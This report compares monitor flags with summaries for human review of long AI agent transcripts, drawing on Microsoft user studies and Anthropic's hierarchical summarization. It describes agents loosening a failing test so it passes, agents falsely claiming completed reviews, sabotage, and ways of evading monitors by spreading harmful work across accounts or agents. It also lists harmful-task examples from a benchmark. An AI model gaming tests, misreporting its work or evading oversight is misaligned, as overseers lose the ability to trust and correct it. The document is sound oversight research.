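# Reviewing Long AI Agent Transcripts: Flagging Suspicious Steps Compared with Summarizing the Run

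## Two ways to review an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It uses a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and decides what to do next, often for hours without a person watching. The software that runs the agent saves a transcript, which reviewers have to use to check whether the agent did the work properly and whether it did anything it shouldn't have. They can read a short transcript themselves, but for a long one they need a second program, usually another language model, to reduce the amount of reading.

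One way to reduce the reading is a summary, a short account of the run that a model writes and the person reads instead of the record. The other is a monitor, a model or program that scores how suspicious the record looks and flags particular steps for the person to open. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing passages and then summarizing the summaries, partly so that people could judge the result without reading the book. Between 2022 and 2024, other OpenAI teams trained models to write critiques of texts and code, and people who saw a critique noticed more flaws than people who didn't. Current tools often offer both kinds of help. For example, Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* introduces a program that summarizes and searches agents' records.

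### What the record holds, and how long it gets

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Many papers call this a trace or a trajectory. A step is one action in the transcript, usually a tool call together with its result. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reasoning is available only with some models and setups, while timestamps, token counts and error codes are usually included as extra data.

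A transcript is different from an outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books flights, the transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Checking the outcome takes little effort and is enough for many purposes, but a correct outcome can hide mistakes made along the way. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which a team of agents answered a quiz question correctly, although one worker spent eight search cycles on the wrong actors. Another worker had to confirm that the man it had found was an actor. It reasoned that he was a software engineer but still answered yes.

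A single agent transcript can be up to hundreds of thousands of tokens long, according to Transluce. A token is the unit in which language models process text, and is about three quarters of an English word. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), 98.5% of 1,170 transcripts of agents working out research ideas exceed 64,000 tokens, and 2.3% exceed 192,000. Step counts are much smaller. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 steps for SWE-bench, a set of bugs to fix in real software, and 33 for TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with a maximum of 200.

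A transcript with few steps can still be long. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) measured 3,973 transcripts of coding agents, which averaged 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters. Much of the length depends on the software around the model. On tasks from the same benchmark, runs with Claude 4 averaged 2,004 lines in one agent framework and 144,587 in another.

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined an extremely long run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write the paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. Together they produced almost 13 million tokens, which would take about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Sub-agents wrote 89% of the tokens, so someone who followed only the lead agent would have missed most of the run.

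Checking a transcript for errors takes longer than reading it. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people with software debugging experience marked every error they could find in two sets of transcripts, which averaged 8 and 33 logged operations. They needed 30 and 40 minutes per transcript, respectively, and four rounds of verification brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. At the fastest of these rates, a little over a minute per operation, a single pass through a 400-step run would take a full working day.

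Even then, the result would be open to dispute. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators checked each step of long transcripts for errors. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.538, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. People also struggle to find things far less subtle than errors. Jyu and colleagues gave five participants five searches, such as finding one transcript among 25 with a command repeated at least 20 times. The participants got 2 of 25 answers right with a plain log viewer and ten minutes, and 21 with a viewer that draws the run as a graph. The study is tiny, and everyone used the plain viewer first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

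Most of this text has no bearing on any one problem, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out about tasks whose transcripts exceed 100,000 tokens. It is therefore reasonable that summaries and flags both leave things out, but they select what to keep differently. A neutral summary describes what the agent did. The model that writes it hasn't been told to look for faults, and it tends to keep whatever took up most of the run. A monitor is given a question at the start and keeps what seems relevant to it.

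### An invented run of 400 steps

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to move its billing software from an old database library to a new one and to finish with all tests passing. The agent takes 400 steps. By step 286, one test, which compares invoice totals with known correct values, has failed three times. At step 287, the agent edits the test to accept totals that are off by up to one dollar instead of one cent. The test then passes, but the bug that makes the totals wrong is still in the software.

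A neutral summary of the run might read:

> The agent replaced the old database library in 31 files of the billing software. It worked through test failures involving date formats and invoice totals, updated several tests, and removed temporary files. All 212 tests now pass.

Every sentence in the summary is true. The phrase "several tests" covers both the edit at step 287 and a handful of edits that the new library really did require. A reviewer who reads the summary concludes that the agent has finished the job and approves the work.

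A monitor with instructions to look for suspicious steps might produce this list:

| Step | What the agent did | Reason for the flag | What the reviewer finds there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Downloaded a package from the internet | Outside code enters the project | The new library; harmless |
| 287 | Raised the permitted error in an invoice test from $0.01 to $1.00 | Test loosened after three failures | The totals are still wrong |
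| 351 | Deleted a folder | Possible loss of data | Temporary files; harmless |

The reviewer opens the three steps. Dubois and colleagues observe that about five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more useful than the entire transcript. With five turns on each side of the three steps, the reviewer reads 33 steps out of 400. The reviewer concludes that the invoice bug remains and sends the work back.

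But the list contains nothing about the other 31 files, so a reviewer who has only the list cannot tell whether the agent finished the migration. If the monitor had scored step 287 as ordinary, the list would have contained only two harmless entries, and the reviewer would have approved the run, just as the reader of the summary did.

The example also favours flags because the whole fault is in one step, while other faults span many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A monitor might well flag the renaming, but the 81 turns of waiting look fine when scored one at a time. Even a two-line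 summary would show that the run had made no progress.

### Three faults that can look alike

Step 287 could come from quite different causes, and the difference matters for how easily a reviewer can find it.

It could be sabotage, meaning that the agent covertly does harm or worse work while appearing to carry out the assigned task. In that case the agent is trying to keep the bug in place. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* identifies this as the concern behind monitoring inside AI companies, where a model with access to safety research could undermine it. A sabotaging agent has reason to describe the step as routine, and a summarizer that relies on the agent's descriptions will make it sound routine too.

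It could be reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In that case, the agent is aiming for 212 passing tests, regardless of the invoices. It may not hide anything, and if the transcript includes its reasoning, the plan may be stated there plainly. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using model-assisted transcript review to find this kind of cheating in its own tests of agents. Scanners are monitors that people run over many stored transcripts to find one specific kind of event. According to Dubois and colleagues, they show more promise on explicit signs of reward hacking than on subtle ones.

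The step could also be an honest mistake. Perhaps the agent misread the new library's manual and believed that larger rounding differences were now normal. In that case, the reasoning around the step is sincere but wrong, and a reviewer has no bad intent to detect. Deshpande and colleagues list many related errors, including misread tool results, invented facts and drift away from the goal.

Honest mistakes also tend to become visible long after they are made. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In a 400-step run, that would put the mistake around step 72 and the symptom about 270 steps later. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted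 on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. If they are roughly right, a reviewer has a fair chance of finding the contradiction in the transcript, provided that something prompts them to compare the two distant passages.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a company has 10,000 runs and 10 of them are bad. The figures in this part are illustrative and assume that errors are independent, meaning that an error on one run, step or layer of summary doesn't change the chance of an error on the next.

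Recall is the share of real problems that a method catches. A monitor with 90% recall catches 9 of the 10 bad runs. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. At a rate of 1%, the monitor flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless runs. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real problem, which here is 9 out of about 109, or about 8%.

So eleven flags in twelve are false, even though most people would call this monitor good. This happens because bad runs are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs were bad, the same monitor would raise 900 true flags and 90 false ones, a precision of 91%.

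Whether 8% is tolerable depends on the audit budget, the number of runs or steps that people have time to inspect. At 40 minutes each, reviewing the 109 flagged runs takes about 73 hours, and reviewing all 10,000 would take more than 6,600. A reviewer who has time for only 40 runs and draws them at random from all 10,000 will find 0.04 bad runs on average, and almost certainly none. If the reviewer draws the 40 at random from the flagged runs instead, the average rises to about 3.3. The monitor can therefore help reviewers find about eighty times as many bad runs per hour, even though most of its flags are wrong.

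Most monitors give a score, and a person sets the threshold for a flag. Lowering that threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a bad run and a harmless one, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

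A high AUC doesn't guarantee high precision. The monitor with 109 flags has an AUC of 0.945 if it gives only two scores, flag or no flag, and ties count as half.

Flagging steps is harder than flagging whole runs because each run has many chances for a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per step, ten times lower than before, a harmless run of 400 steps has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^400). Among 9,990 harmless runs of this length, about 3,300 would have one. To get back to 1% per run, the monitor would have to raise no more than about one false flag in 40,000 steps. Real false alarms probably cluster, since an agent that repeats an odd but harmless command fifty times may draw fifty flags or none, and in that case fewer runs would be affected than calculated here.

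Losses also compound in hierarchical summaries, which are summaries of other summaries. Anthropic uses them to monitor computer use. If each layer keeps a revealing fact 80% of the time, the fact reaches the reader 64% of the time with two layers (0.8 × 0.8) and 51% with three.

The layers probably don't lose facts independently here either. Conspicuous facts survive the first layer more often, and the same facts are likely to survive the second, so 64% is too low as an average over all kinds of facts. It is too high for facts that someone has deliberately made dull. If each layer keeps 50% of those, only a quarter survive both. A layer can also mislead without losing anything. The tool that Pilditch and colleagues built labels each sub-agent by the instructions it received, and they warn that the sub-agent may have done something different.

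### Who reads the output, and when

A person or another model may read the summary or flag. GovAI describes the usual arrangement at AI companies, in which monitors flag transcripts and people judge the flagged ones. Other automatic filters may discard a flagged transcript before anybody sees it. The recall that matters is therefore the share of bad runs that reaches human reviewers. If a monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and a filter passes on 80% of those, the reviewers see 72% of the bad runs.

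Human reviewers bring knowledge of the subject, but they get tired. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents admit new clients. A reviewer who gets a flag there has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this work to computer security, where false alerts are common and 71% of the staff who watch for intrusions report burnout. A model can read everything without tiring, but Pilditch and colleagues caution that a model acting as judge can overstate its confidence and make errors that are hard to verify. Their tool links every label to the turns it came from so that a person can check it.

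Review can happen after the run, which GovAI calls offline monitoring, or while the agent is still working. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, defines real-time failure detection as following the agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flagging anomalies, and either halting the run or calling in a person. Delay matters a great deal when an agent makes a payment or deletes a customer database, but it hardly matters for the loosened invoice test, as long as someone reviews the run before the software goes into use.

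At the per-step rate above, a monitor that halts the agent at every flag would interrupt one in three harmless 400-step runs, and each time the agent would have to wait for a person. Running the monitor also takes computing power, though it takes less if a light check covers everything and a heavier one covers only the suspicious share. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the overhead of one real-time safeguard from 23% to about 1% in this way. Whatever its design, a real-time monitor can't use later steps. When it scores step 287 of a 400-step run, it has the 286 earlier steps to go on but none of the 113 that follow, and the first symptom of an honest mistake may be among those.

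## People checking a web agent's work: three studies at Microsoft

In the invented billing run, the reviewer sent the work back as soon as step 287 was on the screen. Real reviewers often miss what is on the screen, and the layout may affect how much they miss. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, with 12 people in each.

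All three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its screen shows the plan, a description of every action, a short summary of each group of actions, and screenshots of the browser. At the end, it also shows the final answer and a summary of how the agent reached it. The faults in these studies were ordinary mistakes, not sabotage or reward hacking.

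### Steps with summaries in between

The first 12 participants worked at a large technology firm and knew about agents but had never used this one. They ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task still ended with a wrong answer, as did 5 of 10 at the tuna task and 1 of 9 at the pizza task.

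In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The one failed pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. In the tuna task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section. Omissions like this are harder to find in a log because it lists only what the agent did.

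Nine participants found the text, screenshots and plans too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the steps only when something in the answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

The figure of 10 out of 12 reflects the combined performance of the agent and the person, and the study tested no other display for comparison. It shows that people missed many errors when they saw the steps with summaries in between. The next study examined whether people would catch those errors with a different display.

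### Three ways to condense a run

The next 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part before, only had to decide whether Magentic-UI's answer to a question was correct. They imagined that they had asked the question, gone away and come back to a finished run. Software developers seem to work in much the same way. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that the developers they studied mostly reviewed an agent's work afterwards and did little live monitoring.

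Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three condensed displays, with the full log always available alongside:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order.
- The cited text gave the answer, the reasons for it and a brief account of the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The checklist had two parts. It listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, such as a search for train tickets being limited to Fridays, and marked whether the agent had met them. It then listed assumptions that the agent had made on its own, such as a family with museum passes not bringing guests.

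| Display | Right verdicts on wrong outputs | Right verdicts on correct outputs | Average time per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best, but its lead over the flowchart on wrong outputs was only six verdicts. Each display also had its own three questions, so an easier set could have produced the same lead. Scoring differed too, because participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers accepted this as correct for both wrong outputs shown with cited text but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

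People who used the checklist also spent over two minutes longer on each output. They went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text. Some of the checklist's advantage may have come from reading more of the log. Participants seem to have valued the log too. When the researchers asked eight of them what best supported checking an answer, they ranked the full Magentic-UI display first, although the group as a whole liked it least.

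### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Six participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another wrote that the steps seemed logical.

They may well have been right about the process. A flowchart shows the agent's actions in order, so a reader can judge whether this was a good way to answer the question. But it shows little about whether the agent carried out each action properly. A flowchart of the tuna task, for example, might have had four boxes: open the recipe site, go to the appetizers, collect the tuna recipes, save the list. Most people would approve of that plan, and the boxes would be the same whether or not the agent had scrolled down. Readers who judge a run by whether they would have done it the same way will therefore accept both good and bad runs.

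Knowing the process does help when the plan itself is wrong. For a question about hikes recommended by at least three people with children, one participant correctly rejected the answer because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the reviewers had children. People also struggled when a display left out the process. One said that the checklist left the context "very torn apart". Another pointed out that the cited text could reverse the order of the steps, which makes it hard to see an early error that makes everything after it wrong.

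A neutral summary has the same weakness as the flowchart. In the billing run, for example, a competent programmer would also have updated several tests.

Visible evidence can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. Four participants did so partly because the display offered support for those answers, and one wrote that the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Five others left some screenshots unopened when several supported the same point.

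### A checklist linked to the steps

For the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the ordinary Magentic-UI display and compared it with the ordinary display alone. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with each display, and half of the outputs were wrong. In the new version, each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Participants had about five minutes per output and could use the web freely.

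The table gives the main results. The averages in the paper imply the counts.

| Result | Ordinary display | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts overall | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
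| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct output | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary display to 77% with the checklist, a difference of two verdicts. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display. The difference came from two people who rejected correct outputs with the ordinary display, which nobody did with the checklist.

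People who caught an error did so about 15% faster with the checklist. The average times differed by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.65). Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −1.54 to 0.12, and the true effect could be zero.

More worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident with the checklist, rating their confidence at 4.8 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. On this scale, 4 means "moderately confident" and 5 means "quite confident". The effect is large (g = 0.85), but it comes from only 11 missed errors per display, and its interval, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

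With the ordinary display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong output (3.6 on average) than when they accepted a correct one (about 5). Their doubts were a useful warning, so an employer could have asked for a second review of every hesitant approval. With the checklist, average confidence was 4.8 for the wrong outputs people accepted and 4.7 for the correct ones, so a second review of hesitant approvals would probably have missed the errors.

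Two things may explain why the checklist didn't help people catch more errors. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. People also tended to check the parts where a right answer was easy to recognise. Nine of the twelve checked arithmetic, for example, and participants often missed an error elsewhere in the run.

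### Where the green ticks came from

The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, following the agent's own account of its actions. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the checklist also showed it as met. Under this rule, the failed pizza order would have had a green tick beside "three items in the cart".

Each tick only repeated a line in the log, though it looked like the result of a separate check. A reader who sees both may think that two sources agree. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that false ticks may have contributed to the rise in confidence, though they didn't test this. One participant distrusted the ticks because they seemed to express complete certainty. Another approved the outputs because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, which is the "reasonable process" argument applied to a checklist.

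This matters because agents often claim checks that they haven't done. Wang and colleagues mention a run in which a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. They also cite tests by Smyth and colleagues, in which coding agents skipped files they were told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or about 54% of all runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. A checklist based on the agent's own claims could wrongly mark a check as done in many of these runs.

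The assumptions are a more promising part of the checklist, because they give the reader something to disagree with. In the invented billing run, the requirement "invoice totals are correct" would get a tick, since the test passes. An assumption such as "differences of up to one dollar are acceptable" would reveal the fault, but it would appear only if whoever writes the list recognises the edit at step 287 as a decision worth listing. Two participants in the study of condensed displays used the assumptions to find errors. In the last study, two participants worried that a very short list of assumptions meant details were missing.

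A checklist can also draw on better evidence. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) describe a program in which a "manager" model splits a task into criteria and judges each one against both the transcript and the files the agent produced. They tried it on small models that had to create 15 files from a synthetic patient record. One model often used a type of file path that the system rejected, so some of its files were never saved. A single audit raised its completion rate from 44% to 78%. They scored only whether the files existed, so the result applies to missing work and not to wrong contents.

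### Neither a summary nor a set of flags

The linked checklist shares features with both methods that this report compares. Like a summary, it covers the whole task, including the parts that went well, and its purpose is not to find suspicious behaviour. Like a set of flags, it directs the reader to particular steps, and it marks possible problems with a red cross or a question mark. But the marks rest on the agent's account, and no monitor scores the steps for suspicion. A monitor would have to doubt something that the agent had presented as routine in order to flag step 287.

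The ordinary display contains every step and screenshot, so it isn't a pure summary either. The last study compared a full log containing summaries with the same log plus a checklist, highlights and links. It supports the claim that a guide to the steps can save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. Concluding that flags from an independent monitor would do no better would be a stretch.

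The studies have other limits. All 36 places went to employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents, and eight people each filled two places. The researchers tested only one agent, and in the two studies of finished runs they used only questions with a right answer. They made the highlights and checklists by hand, and automatic versions would probably add mistakes. Half of the outputs in the last study were wrong, and people who rarely come across an error may look less carefully.

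### Confident reviewers of faulty code

A larger study points to the same false confidence in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't catch, in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. The study didn't compare ways of displaying a run, and participants reviewed short pieces of code rather than long transcripts.

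They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. In the first round of tasks, for example, it was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones.

In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did more to check the code than run the supplied checks, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

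Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking failed. In 40 cases, people examined a task-specific risk, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other routes. In five cases, people produced the evidence but misread it, so some reviewers would presumably misread a correctly flagged step too.

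Practice with feedback helped participants fix more silent defects. The share they fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant to the task. Their confidence hardly changed. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

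The failed checks are the closest thing in this study to flags, because each came with a comment that pointed out the error. Participants readily found the fault in those cases, but they couldn't move on until the checks passed, and every warning was true. By contrast, a reviewer using the monitor with 8% precision from the earlier example might soon learn to dismiss its flags.

A warning may also make people more careful briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the researchers call this result suggestive.

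One participant said that when the tests and the supplied checks passed, they assumed the solution was correct. Reviewers could easily make the same assumption about a run without flags and so miss errors there too, although nobody in this study had a monitor.

### Looking things up and finding faults

Better displays do help people who already know what they are looking for. Zhao and colleagues asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent transcripts, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Each participant used AgentGUI for one transcript and an existing dashboard for the other. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One unusually low score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for some of the difference in accuracy.

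These were lookup questions, and the quiz gave guidance on where to find the relevant information. The participants in the Python study had no such help and had to work out for themselves that refunds were worth testing, which many failed to do. A good flag can prompt reviewers to ask a question they hadn't thought of, such as "Why did the agent loosen this test?" This is a reason to expect flags to help with subtle errors if the monitor picks the right step, but model-made flags often point to the wrong one.

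### No direct trial of flags against summaries

The obvious way to compare flags with summaries is to give the same reviewers flags for some runs and summaries for others, then count the faults they catch. A search of arXiv preprints from June 2025 onwards found no such trial. One may exist in older papers, news or the wider web, which the search didn't cover.

*Atlas* (2026) compared two ways of reviewing research agents' runs, but neither used flags. Its 14 participants reviewed one run in a step-by-step view and one in a standard workspace with a chat and files. *SearchAuditor* (2026) did give people flags as a working aid. Its four annotators labelled errors in failed runs that averaged about 65,000 tokens. Reading each run from end to end would have been too slow, so a model first proposed a few regions where the error might be. The annotators checked every proposal and could move, relabel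 or discard it.

In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers received each run with a model's verdict on what kind of error it contained and where. They spent about 8 to 12 minutes per run. The annotators for *TRAIL* needed much longer, but the runs and the tasks were different, so the verdicts may not explain the difference in time. Reviewers who see a model's verdict first may also be inclined to agree with it. Measuring that effect would require some reviewers to judge the same runs without the verdict.

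## Anthropic's summaries of summaries for computer use

The participants at Microsoft each had one finished run to judge. Anthropic had far more to review after October 2024, when it launched computer use, a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Some customers were likely to use the feature for spam or fraud, and staff couldn't read enough of the traffic to find them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025 by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system for this problem. It is meant to detect misuse by customers, including cases where Claude did exactly what the customer asked, with no sabotage, reward hacking or mistake of its own.

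### From single requests to a report on a user

A model first summarizes each interaction, meaning one input to Claude and Claude's response. For an agent, an interaction is probably one step of a run, with the earlier steps included in the input. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while its summary contains a few hundred tokens of text, so the summary can be hundreds of times shorter.

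Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single input, so a model can read them together and write a second summary, usually about one user. This usage summary breaks activity down by type, analyses the potential harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a level of harm, which staff use to decide what to review.

A reviewer starts with the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation of Anthropic's rules, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution, because a model that has classified a user as a scammer will tend to cite the interactions that look most like a scam. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

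The system runs alongside classifiers, which are models that label single interactions as harmful or harmless. At launch, Anthropic had classifiers in place for harms it expected, such as creating social media accounts. Anthropic also has a system called Clio, which groups conversations from many users by topic to give a broad view of how people use Claude. The summaries of summaries cover individual users in more depth.

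### What the summarizer looks for

The first summary records the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Judging by that description, it is fairly close to a neutral summary, but outsiders can't check how neutral the wording is because Anthropic withholds the exact prompt to make the summarizer harder to attack. The team can also ask for a harm rating at this stage.

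The prompt for the usage summary contains a request for potential harms, definitions of tiers of harm, and examples of harmful behaviour for each tier. It also includes an instruction to flag overtly harmful use that the definitions leave out. The system is therefore a monitor that explains its flags in a summary, and its results provide little evidence of how well a neutral summary would do.

The first stage has its own weakness. The user's intent doesn't appear on the screen, so the summarizer has to infer it or take the user's word for it. Someone running a click farm, which makes money from fake ad clicks, can tell Claude that the job is to test a website.

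### Harm that no single request shows

The click farm is also the main example in the argument for the system. Clicking a button on a web page could be part of a software test or a fraud, and the two can look identical in a single interaction.

Suppose a user asks for 300 clicks on advertisements, and a classifier gives each request a harm score of 0.02, where 0.5 would trigger a flag. The user's violation rate is zero, and averaging the scores doesn't help because the average is also 0.02. The scores don't include the facts that would reveal the fraud, such as which page was open and whose advertisement it was. Three hundred short summaries can keep those facts, and a model that reads them together may notice that a user who claims to be a tester only tests one company's advertisements.

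The other part of the argument is that classifiers can miss harms nobody has thought of, because developers usually train them to detect a specific set. People could look for new harms in the unflagged traffic, but there is far too much of it, and reading it would intrude on users' privacy. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) also cites privacy as a reason for using the method. The summaries are still sensitive, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to them as to the original text.

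Sumers and colleagues report that their system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, a harm the definitions didn't explicitly cover. But a request like that would look suspicious on its own, so the example is better evidence for open-ended instructions than for combining interactions. They don't report catching a click farm. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour they found was a limited amount of advertisement spam on online marketplaces.

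Someone who has already thought of click farms could find them more easily by counting clicks. Summaries have a clearer advantage when the pattern is hard to count or nobody knows what to count. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions automated influence operations, in which each post may look like ordinary opinion. By then, Anthropic was also using summaries of summaries to look for harmful cyber activity.

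The second model can usually detect a repeated pattern even if the summaries are careless. If each summary has only a 20% chance of naming the advertiser, the 300 clicks still produce about 60 summaries that name it, which should be enough for the second model to notice. If the user had made only one harmful request, its summary would omit the revealing detail 80% of the time, and the second model could still miss it in the other 20%. Repetition doesn't help if the summarizer makes the same omission every time, such as by describing all 300 clicks as "tested a web page".

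The method also depends on which interactions are summarized together. If a fraudster spreads the clicks over 100 accounts, with three in each, a summary of any one account would look harmless. Agents that divide a harmful job among themselves could escape notice in the same way. The same problem can occur on a smaller scale within a single run. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on harm that emerges only across screens and can't be seen in the instruction or any one screen.

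### Anthropic's checks on the summaries

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, which came from real use and internal red-teaming (testers deliberately trying to misuse a system). They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy, meaning that it contained nothing invented, and for completeness. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the summarizer, 96% of summaries were rated at least "Mostly" for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

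These are good results, but Sumers and colleagues don't say how many summaries the staff rated or how many of those covered harmful interactions. "Mostly" also allows minor omissions, and whether an omission is minor depends on the purpose of the review. The raters wanted to know whether a user was doing harm, and for that purpose a summary of the invented billing run could leave out the edit at step 287 and still be complete.

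The usage summaries are harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences. The team measured the precision and recall of the summaries' harm levels against reviewers' judgments and used the results to improve the prompt. It did not publish the precision or recall figures and said only that the summaries were highly reliable indicators of how people used the feature.

If Anthropic published the recall figure, it would likely be too high, because reviewers opened the original interactions only if they agreed that the usage summary pointed to a violation. If the summary left the violation out, they had no reason to look further, and the user would presumably count as harmless. The calculation would therefore leave out the summarizer's worst failures. Checking the original interactions of a random sample of users whose summaries looked harmless would help, but would reduce privacy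 somewhat.

Sumers and colleagues present the method as early research with room for improvement. They were working on automated measures of summary quality at the time.

### The CUAHarm test

Researchers outside Anthropic have since tried the method on agents' runs. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a set of 104 harmful tasks. Half are common malicious prompts, such as a request for fake news. The other 52 require an agent to do harm on a computer, for example by disabling the firewall, adding a hidden user with full privileges or deleting the system logs.

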